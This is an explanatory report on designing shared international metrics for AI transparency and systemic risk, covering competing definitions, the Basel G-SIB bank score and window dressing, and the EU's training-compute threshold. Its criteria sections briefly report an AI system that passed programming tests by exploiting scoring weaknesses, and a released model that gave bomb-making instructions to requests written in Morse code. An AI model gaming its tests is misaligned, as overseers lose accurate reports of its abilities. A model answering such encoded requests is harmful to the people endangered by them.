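# Choosing a transparency or systemic-risk metric for AI as a shared international standard

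## What a shared metric is for and the criteria it must meet

A metric for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that turns observations of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, into a number or a grade. Some metrics measure transparency, meaning how much a developer tells others about its systems, and others measure systemic risk, the risk of harm that spreads through a sector or a whole society. One reason for countries to share metrics is that the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, come mostly from the United States and China but affect everyone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of frontier models. Their governments have to write rules for models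 whose developers they have little power over, and they depend on figures that others produce.

According to Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, countries with quite different approaches to regulation agree that test results often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. Sometimes the results are inflated or the test environment differs too much from the place where people use the system. The essay is one person's opinion, but on this point it follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts prepared.

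### Three jobs for one number

A legal duty can begin when a shared metric passes a set value, called a threshold. The best-known threshold in AI law is the EU's, which applies a presumption to models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. A shared metric can also help a ministry or a buyer see which company discloses more or which model is more dangerous. A third use is tracking change over time. For example, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Schwab and colleagues treat these figures as a sign of a rising trend, but not as a complete record.

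A metric that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) explains that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, places the heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The user count works well as a trigger because a platform can calculate it and anticipate the duty. But if a platform changed its recommendation algorithm and illegal content reached ten times as many people, anyone using the user count to track risk would miss the increase. A count of incidents might capture it, but only after the harm had occurred, which is too late for deciding who should have taken precautions.

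Financial regulators faced the same difficulty after the financial crisis. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, the central banks' own bank) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) prepared advice for the G20 governments on how to recognise institutions whose failure would damage the whole system. Their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) made the form of the assessment depend on its purpose, whether that was deciding whom to regulate, deciding how strictly, or managing a crisis. It also warned against drawing a sharp line between systemic and non-systemic institutions, because an institution that hardly matters in calm years may matter a great deal in a panic.

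A law still needs a threshold. It is sensible to treat that threshold as a policy choice that legislators add to a measurement, as Hacker and colleagues argue for AI. Legislators may want to spare small companies or concentrate enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. These are good reasons for a threshold, but they are not evidence that everything below it is harmless.

### Transparency and systemic risk as constructs

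A construct is what a metric is designed to measure. Unlike temperature, which is a physical quantity, transparency and systemic risk are abstractions that lawmakers and standards writers have defined differently.

Transparency, broadly, is the degree to which a developer or operator gives people the information they need about an AI system. The difficulty is deciding which information to give and to whom. Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, including the EU AI Act, the international terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989, and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard on ethical design. They drew up 24 criteria, such as whether a document relates transparency to training data, and marked each document yes, no or unclear on every criterion. At least two of them read each document.

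Genovesi and colleagues found that no two of the seven documents have fully compatible conceptions of transparency. All seven connect transparency with training data and treat users as an audience, and six include explanations of particular outputs. ISO/IEC 22989 extends transparency to a model's weights, the numbers that training sets inside it, but the AI Act does not. Only the AI Act and a German specification, VDE SPEC 90012, clearly name regulators as an audience, which is awkward for anyone who wants a transparency score for regulators. The sample is small and European in outlook, so conceptions may well vary more worldwide.

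The designer of a transparency index, a single score that combines scores on many indicators, has to choose an audience before choosing the indicators. A patient wants to know why a system recommended a treatment, while an auditor wants the test records. If a developer gave one of them everything they needed and the other almost nothing, an average of the two results would not show how well it had served either.

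The disagreement over systemic risk goes deeper. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must significantly affect the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies make with it. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

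The IMF, BIS and FSB define systemic risk as the risk that damage to all or part of the financial system interrupts financial services, with potentially serious consequences for the real economy. Under this definition, a fall in asset prices that makes households poorer counts only if it also disrupts a financial service. The International Association of Deposit Insurers uses almost identical wording in its glossary entry, *Systemic Risk*. Finance therefore has a definition of systemic risk that several bodies share, which AI still lacks.

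The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) offers a third idea, the serious AI hazard. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) apply the term to events or circumstances in which an AI system could plausibly cause grave harm. Such harm includes the death of even one person, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, and disruption that a society cannot handle with its own resources.

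Three invented cases show how far apart the definitions lie.

| Case | AI Act: systemic risk? | IMF, BIS and FSB: systemic risk? | OECD: serious AI hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital assistant that runs on an older model could recommend a fatal dose to one patient | No: the risk is not specific to the most advanced models | No: financial services continue | Yes: one death suffices |
| Many banks rely on the same older model, and one error could stop lending at all of them | Probably not, since an older model carries the risk | Yes | Yes, if the harm to property or communities is serious |
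| A new model could help novices make a biological weapon far better than older models can | Yes | Only if an attack disrupted financial services | Yes |

The sharpest conflict is over where the risk lies. The AI Act attributes it to a model's capabilities, while the financial definition attributes it to the connections between institutions. The IMF, BIS and FSB note that the same bank becomes more or less systemic as the arrangements around it change, for example when a country improves its procedures for handling a failed bank. Hacker and colleagues call the Act's approach a conceptual error and point to image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nudes of others. They also consider a more generous reading, on which a risk counts as "specific" if advanced models raise it markedly above the level of older ones. That reading makes sense of the biological-weapon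 case, and they think it is the one that prevails, but it still leaves out any risk that is equally high in old and new models, however high.

A regulator could learn something about systemic risk in the AI Act's sense from a laboratory test of one model. No such test could establish systemic risk in the financial sense, because it yields no information about who relies on the model or what could replace it. The OECD's term creates a different problem, because Perset and Aranda count a system's design, training and operating context among the hazards and leave each jurisdiction free to decide what is serious. Two countries could count hazards carefully and still produce totals that can't be compared.

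### The seven criteria

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for treating all this as a measurement problem. It lists research priorities that grew out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore with more than 100 participants from eleven countries. Song, Xue and colleagues call for a metrology, or science of measurement, for AI risk. They judge that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that better ones would reduce the need for large safety margins.

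The less accurate a test is, the larger the safety margin a regulator needs. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 50 of the 100 tasks in a test. If the test can understate its ability by 20 tasks, a cautious regulator has to act at a score of 30. If the error is at most 5 tasks, the regulator can wait until 45. With the less accurate test, the regulator therefore has to act on models scoring between 30 and 45 that it could otherwise have left alone. The document reports opinions about research and contains no measurements. Still, its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government institutes who design and run such tests, so their dissatisfaction carries some weight.

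Validity is how far a metric measures its construct and supports the decisions that people base on it. A metric fails on validity if it flags a huge model that hardly anyone uses and misses a small one that runs inside critical infrastructure, an error that Hacker and colleagues expect from any rule that looks only at training computation. Song and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Internal validity means that a score reflects a real ability and not some quirk of the test. A model that always picks the longest option in a multiple-choice exam may do well without knowing the subject.
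- External validity means that the result holds outside the test. One recent system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, and this came to light only after its release. A test that used plain English requests could not have found it.
- Construct validity means that the test captures the abstract idea in its title, such as deception or a tendency to seek power. Tests of AI systems' values can give very different results after simple changes to the design of the experiment, which makes it doubtful that they have found any stable values at all.

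Repeatability is how closely different people or institutes agree when they apply the same metric to the same system. It fails when, for example, two institutes run the same benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) on the same model but publish scores twenty points apart because they used different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. Results that agree can still be wrong, just as a miscalibrated scale shows everyone the same wrong weight.

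A metric is measurable across architectures if people can compute it for systems built in different ways and the result means the same thing for each. Song and colleagues mention a difficult case, in which a separate filter that blocks questions about biological weapons may count as part of the AI system or as something outside it. If one developer trains its model to refuse such questions and another relies on a filter, a metric that tests the bare model gives the second developer a far worse grade, although customers of both get the same refusals. Testing only the finished product would hide a difference between the models that matters if someone steals the second one without its filter.

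A metric's resistance to gaming is how hard it is to improve the score without improving what it is meant to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in the 1970s with monetary policy in mind, is usually worded as follows: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose that a transparency index awards one point for publishing a usage policy and one for describing the sources of the training data. Before anything depends on the index, open companies tend to publish both and secretive ones neither, so each item is a fair sign of openness. Then a government decides to buy only from companies above a certain score. A lawyer can write a usage policy in an afternoon, whereas a description of training data may invite a copyright suit, so a company that is one point short writes the policy.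 Its score rises without its revealing anything it wanted to hide, and the usage policy no longer separates open companies from secretive ones.

In 2009, the IMF, BIS and FSB held back from setting very specific criteria, partly because these would give firms an incentive to game the system. AI adds a problem that banking supervisors never had, because the AI being tested can itself game the test. Song and colleagues cite an AI system that passed programming tests by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring, without solving the problems.

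Comparability over time means that users can compare this year's value with last year's, even after the metric has been updated. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk meets this criterion poorly because it judges models against the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Hacker and colleagues call the result a "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its systemic-risk status when a competitor releases a better one, even though its own risks and uses have not changed.

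Checkability is whether someone other than the developer can verify a metric's value, and how much time, access and staff that takes. A refusal rate fails this criterion completely if the company calculates it from private tests on a version of the model that no outsider can reach. If a check takes months of privileged access and a large specialist staff, only a few governments can carry it out.

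Adoptability is whether states and developers with different laws, languages and interests could accept the metric. Brazil or Japan would have little reason to use a risk score that counted only effects on the EU market. Differences in legal vocabulary are harder to overcome. In the sample of Schwab and colleagues, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, so a metric for such models would often have no matching legal category. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, centres on "catastrophic risk", a category with no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. More encouragingly, Song and colleagues list risk thresholds among the things that competitors may find it in their own interest to share, and compare them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange.

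### Criteria that work against each other

No metric can fully meet all seven criteria, because some of them conflict. The clearest example is whether to publish test questions. If the questions are public, anyone can rerun the test, inspect the answer key and judge whether the tasks match the test's title, but a developer can also train its next model on them. Keeping the questions secret prevents this but leaves outsiders with nothing to examine if they doubt a published score. Song and colleagues want both secure evaluation materials and independent audits. Their ideal is a double-blind arrangement in which the evaluator has no direct access to the model's parameters and the developer does not know exactly which tests the evaluator runs. This protects the two parties from each other, but a government that is neither of them still has to take the evaluator's word. It could ask a second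 institute to hold the questions too and repeat a sample of the runs, which raises the chance of a leak, or require the evaluator to publish old questions when it retires them, which creates a constant need for new ones.

Adding new items creates the other conflict, between keeping an index relevant and keeping its scores comparable over time. Suppose an index has 100 yes-or-no items, and its editors replace 15 that every company now satisfies with 15 that no company satisfies yet. Every score falls by 15 points, even though no company discloses less than before. If the editors keep the old items, the scores gradually approach 100 and no longer distinguish between companies.

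Statistical offices have a similar problem with consumer price indices and solve it by linking the old and new series through a period of overlap. If a company scores 60 on the old index and 45 on the new one in the same year, and 54 on the new one a year later, its linked score is 60 × 54/45 = 72. This calculation is valid only if both versions measure the same construct in a constant proportion, which is hard to defend when the new items concern, say, AI agents that act on their own and the old items predate them. Someone also has to pay for scoring every company twice in the overlap year. A break between versions doesn't affect comparisons of companies within one year, but it makes a record of change unreliable unless the link is sound.

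### Bodies that could adopt a metric

Several bodies could turn a metric into a shared standard, and their powers differ. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) write standards, such as ISO/IEC 22989, that national standards bodies vote on. Companies follow these standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. The OECD brings governments to common definitions, as it did with incidents and hazards, and runs a reporting framework that developers of advanced AI can join. The EU can give a metric legal force, and its AI Act provides for harmonised standards and common specifications that companies can use to comply. Government AI institutes, which cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and have issued joint guidance on testing, have practical experience of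 running evaluations but seldom have matching authority. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample the power to act on their findings, and that among the twenty jurisdictions only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

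## The systemic-importance score for banks

Bank supervisors already share a quantitative metric of systemic risk. Every November the Financial Stability Board publishes a list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could cause a crisis far beyond their home countries. Every bank on the list has to hold extra capital. The Board named the first group in 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The Board bases each list on a score that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the main international body for bank rules, calculates each year. The 2026 list has 29 banks, according to Gandel's *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026). Eight are American and five are Chinese, so the two countries that produce most of the leading AI models already accept a common risk score in another industry.

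The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely that failure is, so a large, prudent bank scores higher than a small, reckless one. The Basel Committee sets out the method in *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of its rulebook. The Committee says there that it uses simple indicators instead of modelling a crisis because it considers them more robust than the available models and because together they cover many dimensions of a bank's importance.

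### How the Committee calculates the score

The Committee starts with a sample of banks that represents the whole banking sector. The sample includes the world's 75 largest banks, any others on the previous year's list, and further banks that national supervisors propose. Each bank reports thirteen amounts, which the Committee groups into five categories, each worth 20 percent of the score.

| Category | Indicators | Why a large share matters |
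|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Other banks cannot quickly take over the business |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country | Authorities in several countries have to coordinate |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to financial institutions, borrowing from them, securities outstanding | Losses spread through contracts |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients, payments, underwriting of shares and bonds, trading volume | Customers lose services that few others provide |
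| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives, assets that are hard to value, securities held for trading or sale | Winding up the bank takes longer and costs more |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the sample total and multiplies the result by 10,000 to express it in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A bank with 3 percent of the total gets 300 basis points. The Committee averages the indicators within each category, giving underwriting and trading volume each half the weight of either of the other two substitutability indicators. It then averages the five category scores and rounds to a whole number.

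The substitutability category is the one exception to this arithmetic. In 2013 the Committee found that it had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody, and capped it at 500 points. A custodian with 12 percent of the sample's total would otherwise get 1,200 points in this category, so the cap lowers its overall score by 140 points, more than the width of a capital bracket. The Committee hoped to find a method that would make the cap unnecessary, but the cap still applies.

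The Basel Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the current cut-off as 130 points. Scores above it are grouped into buckets, each 100 points wide. The extra capital must be common equity, which is chiefly shareholders' money. The Committee sets it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The last column counts the banks in the 2026 list, as reproduced in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

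| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

Bucket 5 is intentionally empty. Its surcharge is one percentage point higher than bucket 4's, which discourages the largest bank from growing into it.

Suppose that a bank has 2 percent of the sample's total for size, 3 percent for cross-jurisdictional activity, 4 percent for interconnectedness, 1 percent for substitutability and 2 percent for complexity. Its score is

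(200 + 300 + 400 + 100 + 200) ÷ 5 = 240.

The bank belongs in bucket 2 and owes a surcharge of 1.5 percent. Just before the reporting date, it lets some short-term foreign loans expire, and a few days later it makes them again. On the date itself its share of cross-jurisdictional activity is 2.4 percent, and the score is

(200 + 240 + 400 + 100 + 200) ÷ 5 = 228.

The boundary is 230, so the surcharge falls to 1.0 percent. If the bank has risk-weighted assets of €1 trillion, it needs €5 billion less capital, although its failure would do as much damage as before on almost every day of the year.

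Supervisors can override the score by adding a bank that scores below 130 to the list or by moving a bank to another bucket, but the Committee expects them to do so only in rare and exceptional cases. They must document their reasons with verifiable evidence. A home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its own bank's capital requirement than to raise it, and the reverse is true for a foreign authority. The Financial Stability Board and the national authorities make the final decision in consultation with the Committee.

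Supervisors are not allowed to consider how well a country could handle a bank's failure when they score the bank. This rule makes the score somewhat less valid, because good procedures for handling a failure do make a bank less systemic, but it stops governments from arguing for lower scores by citing the quality of their own laws.

### Year-end window dressing

Real banks do what the invented bank did, cutting their activity shortly before a reporting date to look safer or less important than they are. Supervisors call this window dressing, and it is an example of Goodhart's law affecting a metric on which billions of euros depend.

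*Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019), an early study from the European Central Bank, found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end and so lowered their capital requirements. Banks with more to gain, and those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust, made larger cuts. But business also slows over the holidays, and several other rules and levies depend on year-end figures, so a December dip is not proof that this score caused it.

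The best evidence on the cause is in Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*. The three economists, from the Bank of England, the BIS and the ECB, had confidential quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to mid-2022. They concentrated on over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that two parties agree directly instead of on an exchange. The size of these contracts is their notional amount, the sum from which the parties calculate what they owe each other. The 70 banks accounted for 97 percent of the world total. For each bank and year, the economists compared the fourth quarter (Q4) with the quarters on either side:

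window dressing = [(Q3 − Q4) + (next Q1 − Q4)] ÷ [½ × (Q3 + next Q1)] × 100.

A bank that goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100 gets a value of 20, because the formula counts both the fall and the rebound.

To separate the effect of the score from the holiday lull, Naylor and colleagues compared banks near a bucket boundary with banks in the middle of a bucket, before and after the surcharge began to apply in 2016. Both groups have the same holidays, but a bank near a boundary can save a lot of capital with a small cut in its score, while a bank in the middle saves none. They adjusted for differences such as size and business model. The groups had behaved broadly alike before the surcharge, but afterwards banks near a boundary cut their derivatives at year-end significantly more than the others. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the total year-end fall to the score, a yearly reduction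 of about €30 trillion, or around 5 percent of global activity. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), a later summary, gives a range of 3 to 5 percent.

That is a large response to an indicator that makes up only a fifteenth of the score. A bank with 4 percent of all such derivatives gets about 27 points from them, and cutting its holdings by a tenth lowers its score by fewer than three points, so only a bank very close to a boundary would have reason to do it. The sharpest cuts came from banks that expected to finish just below a boundary. Those just above one cut less, perhaps because they expected supervisors to move them back up. Banks that already faced a higher national surcharge, and so had nothing to gain from a lower score, also tended to cut less. Holidays don't easily explain either pattern. The results for repos, a form of short-term borrowing against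 securities, were in the same direction but less robust.

To see how often the cuts changed a bank's treatment, Garcia and colleagues (2023), whose work Naylor and colleagues review, compared EU banks' official year-end scores with estimates for neighbouring quarter-ends. Between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements than the quarterly figures implied, and three stayed off the list. In *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a Bundesbank paper with a worldwide sample, Pliszka and Schlam (2025) found that G-SIBs cut their year-end exposures by roughly twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early the next year.

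GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three trade associations for banks and derivatives dealers, told the Committee that it had no robust proof of window dressing. This objection had some force against the early studies, which often compared G-SIBs with banks that had quite different businesses, but it has much less against a comparison based on distance from a boundary. The industry can reasonably complain that the data are confidential and that outsiders cannot rerun the main study.

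Window dressing also affects banks that don't practise it. When the invented bank cuts its foreign loans, it reduces the sample's total as well as its own amount. The overall score of a competitor with 4 percent of the same category then rises by about half a point, even though the competitor has changed nothing. Torstensson and Welz (2023) point out in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework* that reduced activity around reporting dates can also hurt markets by amplifying a shock that arrives at the same time.

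### Averages as a remedy

As a remedy, the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (March 2024) proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year for ten of the thirteen indicators. The other three (payments, underwriting and trading volume) are already totals for the whole year. The Committee asked for comments on averages of daily, month-end and quarter-end values, and saw benefits in daily averages because they would remove the incentive to lower the indicators on any particular date.

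More frequent averaging makes it harder for a bank to lower its score with temporary cuts. If the invented bank cuts its foreign loans only around the end of December, a quarter-end average puts its share at 2.85 percent and its score at 237. A month-end average gives 239, and a daily average leaves the score at 240 after rounding. All three keep the bank in bucket 2. With quarter-end averages, however, the bank could make the same cut at the end of every quarter and get back to 228. With daily averages, it would have to reduce its foreign business for most of the year, which really would make it less important. Averaging does not change the jump in required capital at each boundary, so a bank at 231 would still have a strong reason to lower its score by two points.

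Daily figures cost more to produce, and some assets are hard to value every day, so the Committee considered lighter reporting requirements for less important banks and for indicators that are hard to calculate daily. It warned, however, that banks might then shift their window dressing to whatever they still reported less often. The Financial Services Forum (2024), which represents the largest US banks, argued that no country should set its own averaging rule before the Committee had decided. That argument is sound because each bank's score depends on figures from all the others.

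The new rule was to apply from January 2027. The Basel Committee's page for *Global systemically important banks* (2024) lists the consultation as closed, but I found no final standard or announcement of a withdrawal. The 2026 list still relied on year-end figures, but this doesn't show whether the rule was adopted, because the proposed timetable was to start with end-2026 data.

### Why countries could adopt the score

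The Basel Committee (2025) says that its decisions have "no legal force" and that it relies on its members' commitments. National authorities enforce its standards. In November 2026, France's banking supervisor told BNP Paribas to hold a 2 percent buffer from January 2028 (Boursorama, *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR*, 2026). In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations contains the same 130-point cut-off, and the Federal Reserve then sets the surcharge by a second, usually stricter method. The Committee's rules are minimum standards, so a country can set stricter ones without leaving the system. The Committee also grades its members on how closely their national rules follow its standards.

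It also helped that outsiders can check the scores. The Committee publishes the formula, the cut-off, the sample totals and each bank's thirteen amounts, so anyone with a spreadsheet can approximate a score, although banks sometimes correct their figures after publishing them. Banks supply the data, but national authorities validate it (Basel Committee, 2025). Many of the amounts come from accounts that large banks already have to keep and have audited.

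A published formula would be the easiest of these features to reproduce for AI, and the data would be much harder. All thirteen indicators are amounts of money, so the Committee can put a custodian and a retail lender on one scale, though the scoring still needed a cap. AI has no common unit for how heavily hospitals rely on a model or how long they would need to replace it. No group of national authorities collects and validates such figures from all the large developers every year.

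AI also lacks the national enforcement that banks face. A bank cannot operate without a licence from a supervisor who can inspect its books, but most governments have no comparable power over AI developers.

An AI metric closely copied from the bank score would also be slow. BNP Paribas's place on the 2026 list is based on its balance sheet at the end of 2025. The higher requirement takes effect two years after that date, and an AI developer can replace its main model several times in that period.

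### Rising totals and constant shares

A more basic objection is that a relative score cannot show whether total risk is rising. Each bank's score is an average of its shares, so the scores of all the banks in the sample add up to 10,000 every year, or slightly less because of the cap. The total would be the same if every bank doubled its lending to the others.

A bank's size score can stay the same while its exposures grow, because the Committee divides them by the sample's current total. That total, which the Committee publishes, rose from €66.3 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024, an increase of 69 percent. A bank with 2 percent of the total at both dates scored 200 each time, although its exposures grew from about €1.3 trillion to €2.2 trillion. If the Committee had kept dividing by the 2013 total, the score would have risen to 339. Although the unchanged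 score leaves out any increase in risk, 339 would overstate it, because some of the growth is inflation and some probably comes from a wider definition that now includes insurance subsidiaries.

This matters less than it seems because the Committee mainly uses the score to identify which banks need more capital than others, and shares work well for that. The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, so a bank that doubles those assets has to hold twice as much extra capital even if its bucket stays the same. An absolute score would need regular adjustment for inflation, or more and more banks would cross the cut-off just because prices had risen.

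The score fails as a record of change over time, though, and a similar score for AI would fail faster because the leading developers tend to advance together. If five of them each doubled the number of hospitals and power grids that depended on their models, their shares would stay the same. A regulator could still use the shares to decide which developer to supervise most closely, but it would also have to publish the totals, as the Committee does for banks, to show whether society's dependence on AI was growing.

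## Training compute as a legal threshold

The bank score uses money as its common unit. The nearest equivalent in AI is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. According to *Article 51*, the European Commission's official online text of that provision, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act classifies a model with high-impact capabilities as a model with systemic risk.

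The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these rules. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

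A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission treats meeting both conditions only as an indication. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets both conditions but is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow task. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, but chose it because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

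### Rebuttal and designation

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that it will cross it. Providers plan their computing time well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was made.

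The provider can argue in the same notification that its model does not have high-impact capabilities. It has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 should find this easier to show than one at 5 × 10^25. Safety measures don't count as an argument, because the Commission regards them as managing a risk that the model still poses. The full duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

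The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must find, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the computation used in training (or its cost, duration or energy use), the types of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

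Annex XIII partly addresses the objection that a compute threshold misses small models with many users. But providers below the threshold don't have to notify the Commission, so the Commission has to find these models itself.

### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An ordinary, "dense" model uses practically all its parameters, the numbers set during training, to process each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so for a model with N parameters, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2N FLOP per token.

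Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. It involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One carries the error back through the model's layers, and the other determines the change to each parameter. The backward pass therefore costs 4N FLOP per token. For D training tokens, the total is

C = 2ND + 4ND = 6ND.

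The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which is small unless the text is very long.

Take a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

These figures are for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives the same total and credits it to the Austrian regulator RTR. The model's training compute is almost four times the EU's threshold.

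A mixture-of-experts model needs more care. Its developers divide much of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose that such a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and assume that it trained on 20 trillion tokens. The two possible counts are

active parameters: 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

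all parameters: 6 × (1.05 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The lower figure is correct, because the legal threshold is measured in operations and an inactive parameter performs none. The higher figure is 21 times too large. The mistake is easy to make because the Commission's guidelines define N (written there as P) as the total number of parameters, but they give this formula only for dense models. Their method for other designs is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which gives the lower figure. By that count, the model would reach the threshold after training on 34 trillion tokens.

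A provider can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For an H100, a widely used AI chip, the Commission's worked example assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks. If the true utilisation was 40 percent, the same chip-hours produced 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model is below the 10^25 threshold.

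The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so a reported figure anywhere between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could belong to a model on either side of the threshold. The error matters little for a model at 10^26 FLOP but a great deal for one that a developer has planned to finish just under the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined these problems for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They compare the two ways of estimating compute, discuss the difficulty of applying them to complex architectures, and see a need for standardised methods.

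### The tenfold gap between Europe and the American states

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which Schwab and colleagues describe as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The dense model in the example, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in either state. The mixture-of-experts model is below both the EU and state thresholds, but it would be above both if someone mistakenly counted all its parameters.

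SB 53 counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, much as the EU does. But its 10^26 figure is part of a definition rather than a presumption as in the EU, so a developer above it cannot get an exemption by arguing that its model is unremarkable. California also has no counterpart to Annex XIII for dangerous models below the threshold.

The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 also affects which countries have companies covered by the rules. Using estimates of training compute up to the end of July 2026, Schwab and colleagues place both Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, below 10^26, so they treat both countries as having no frontier developer. That could well change at 10^25. Governments can set different thresholds and still share the metric, but they would need to agree on how to count compute, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's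 detailed counting rules.

### Designs that separate compute from capability

The mixture-of-experts example shows that FLOP totals can mean different things for different models. The sparse model has more than twice as many parameters as the dense one but needed less than a sixth of the computation. Developers choose this design because the additional parameters can improve a model without adding much computation per token. A regulator can calculate FLOP for both, so the metric is measurable across architectures, but the regulator cannot assume that equal totals mean equal capabilities. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, makes the related objection that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart significantly from the AI Act's original technological neutrality.

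With other techniques, it is also unclear which computation belongs in the total. The Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it makes several exceptions.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Yes |
| The provider's own later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including what the provider discards | Yes |
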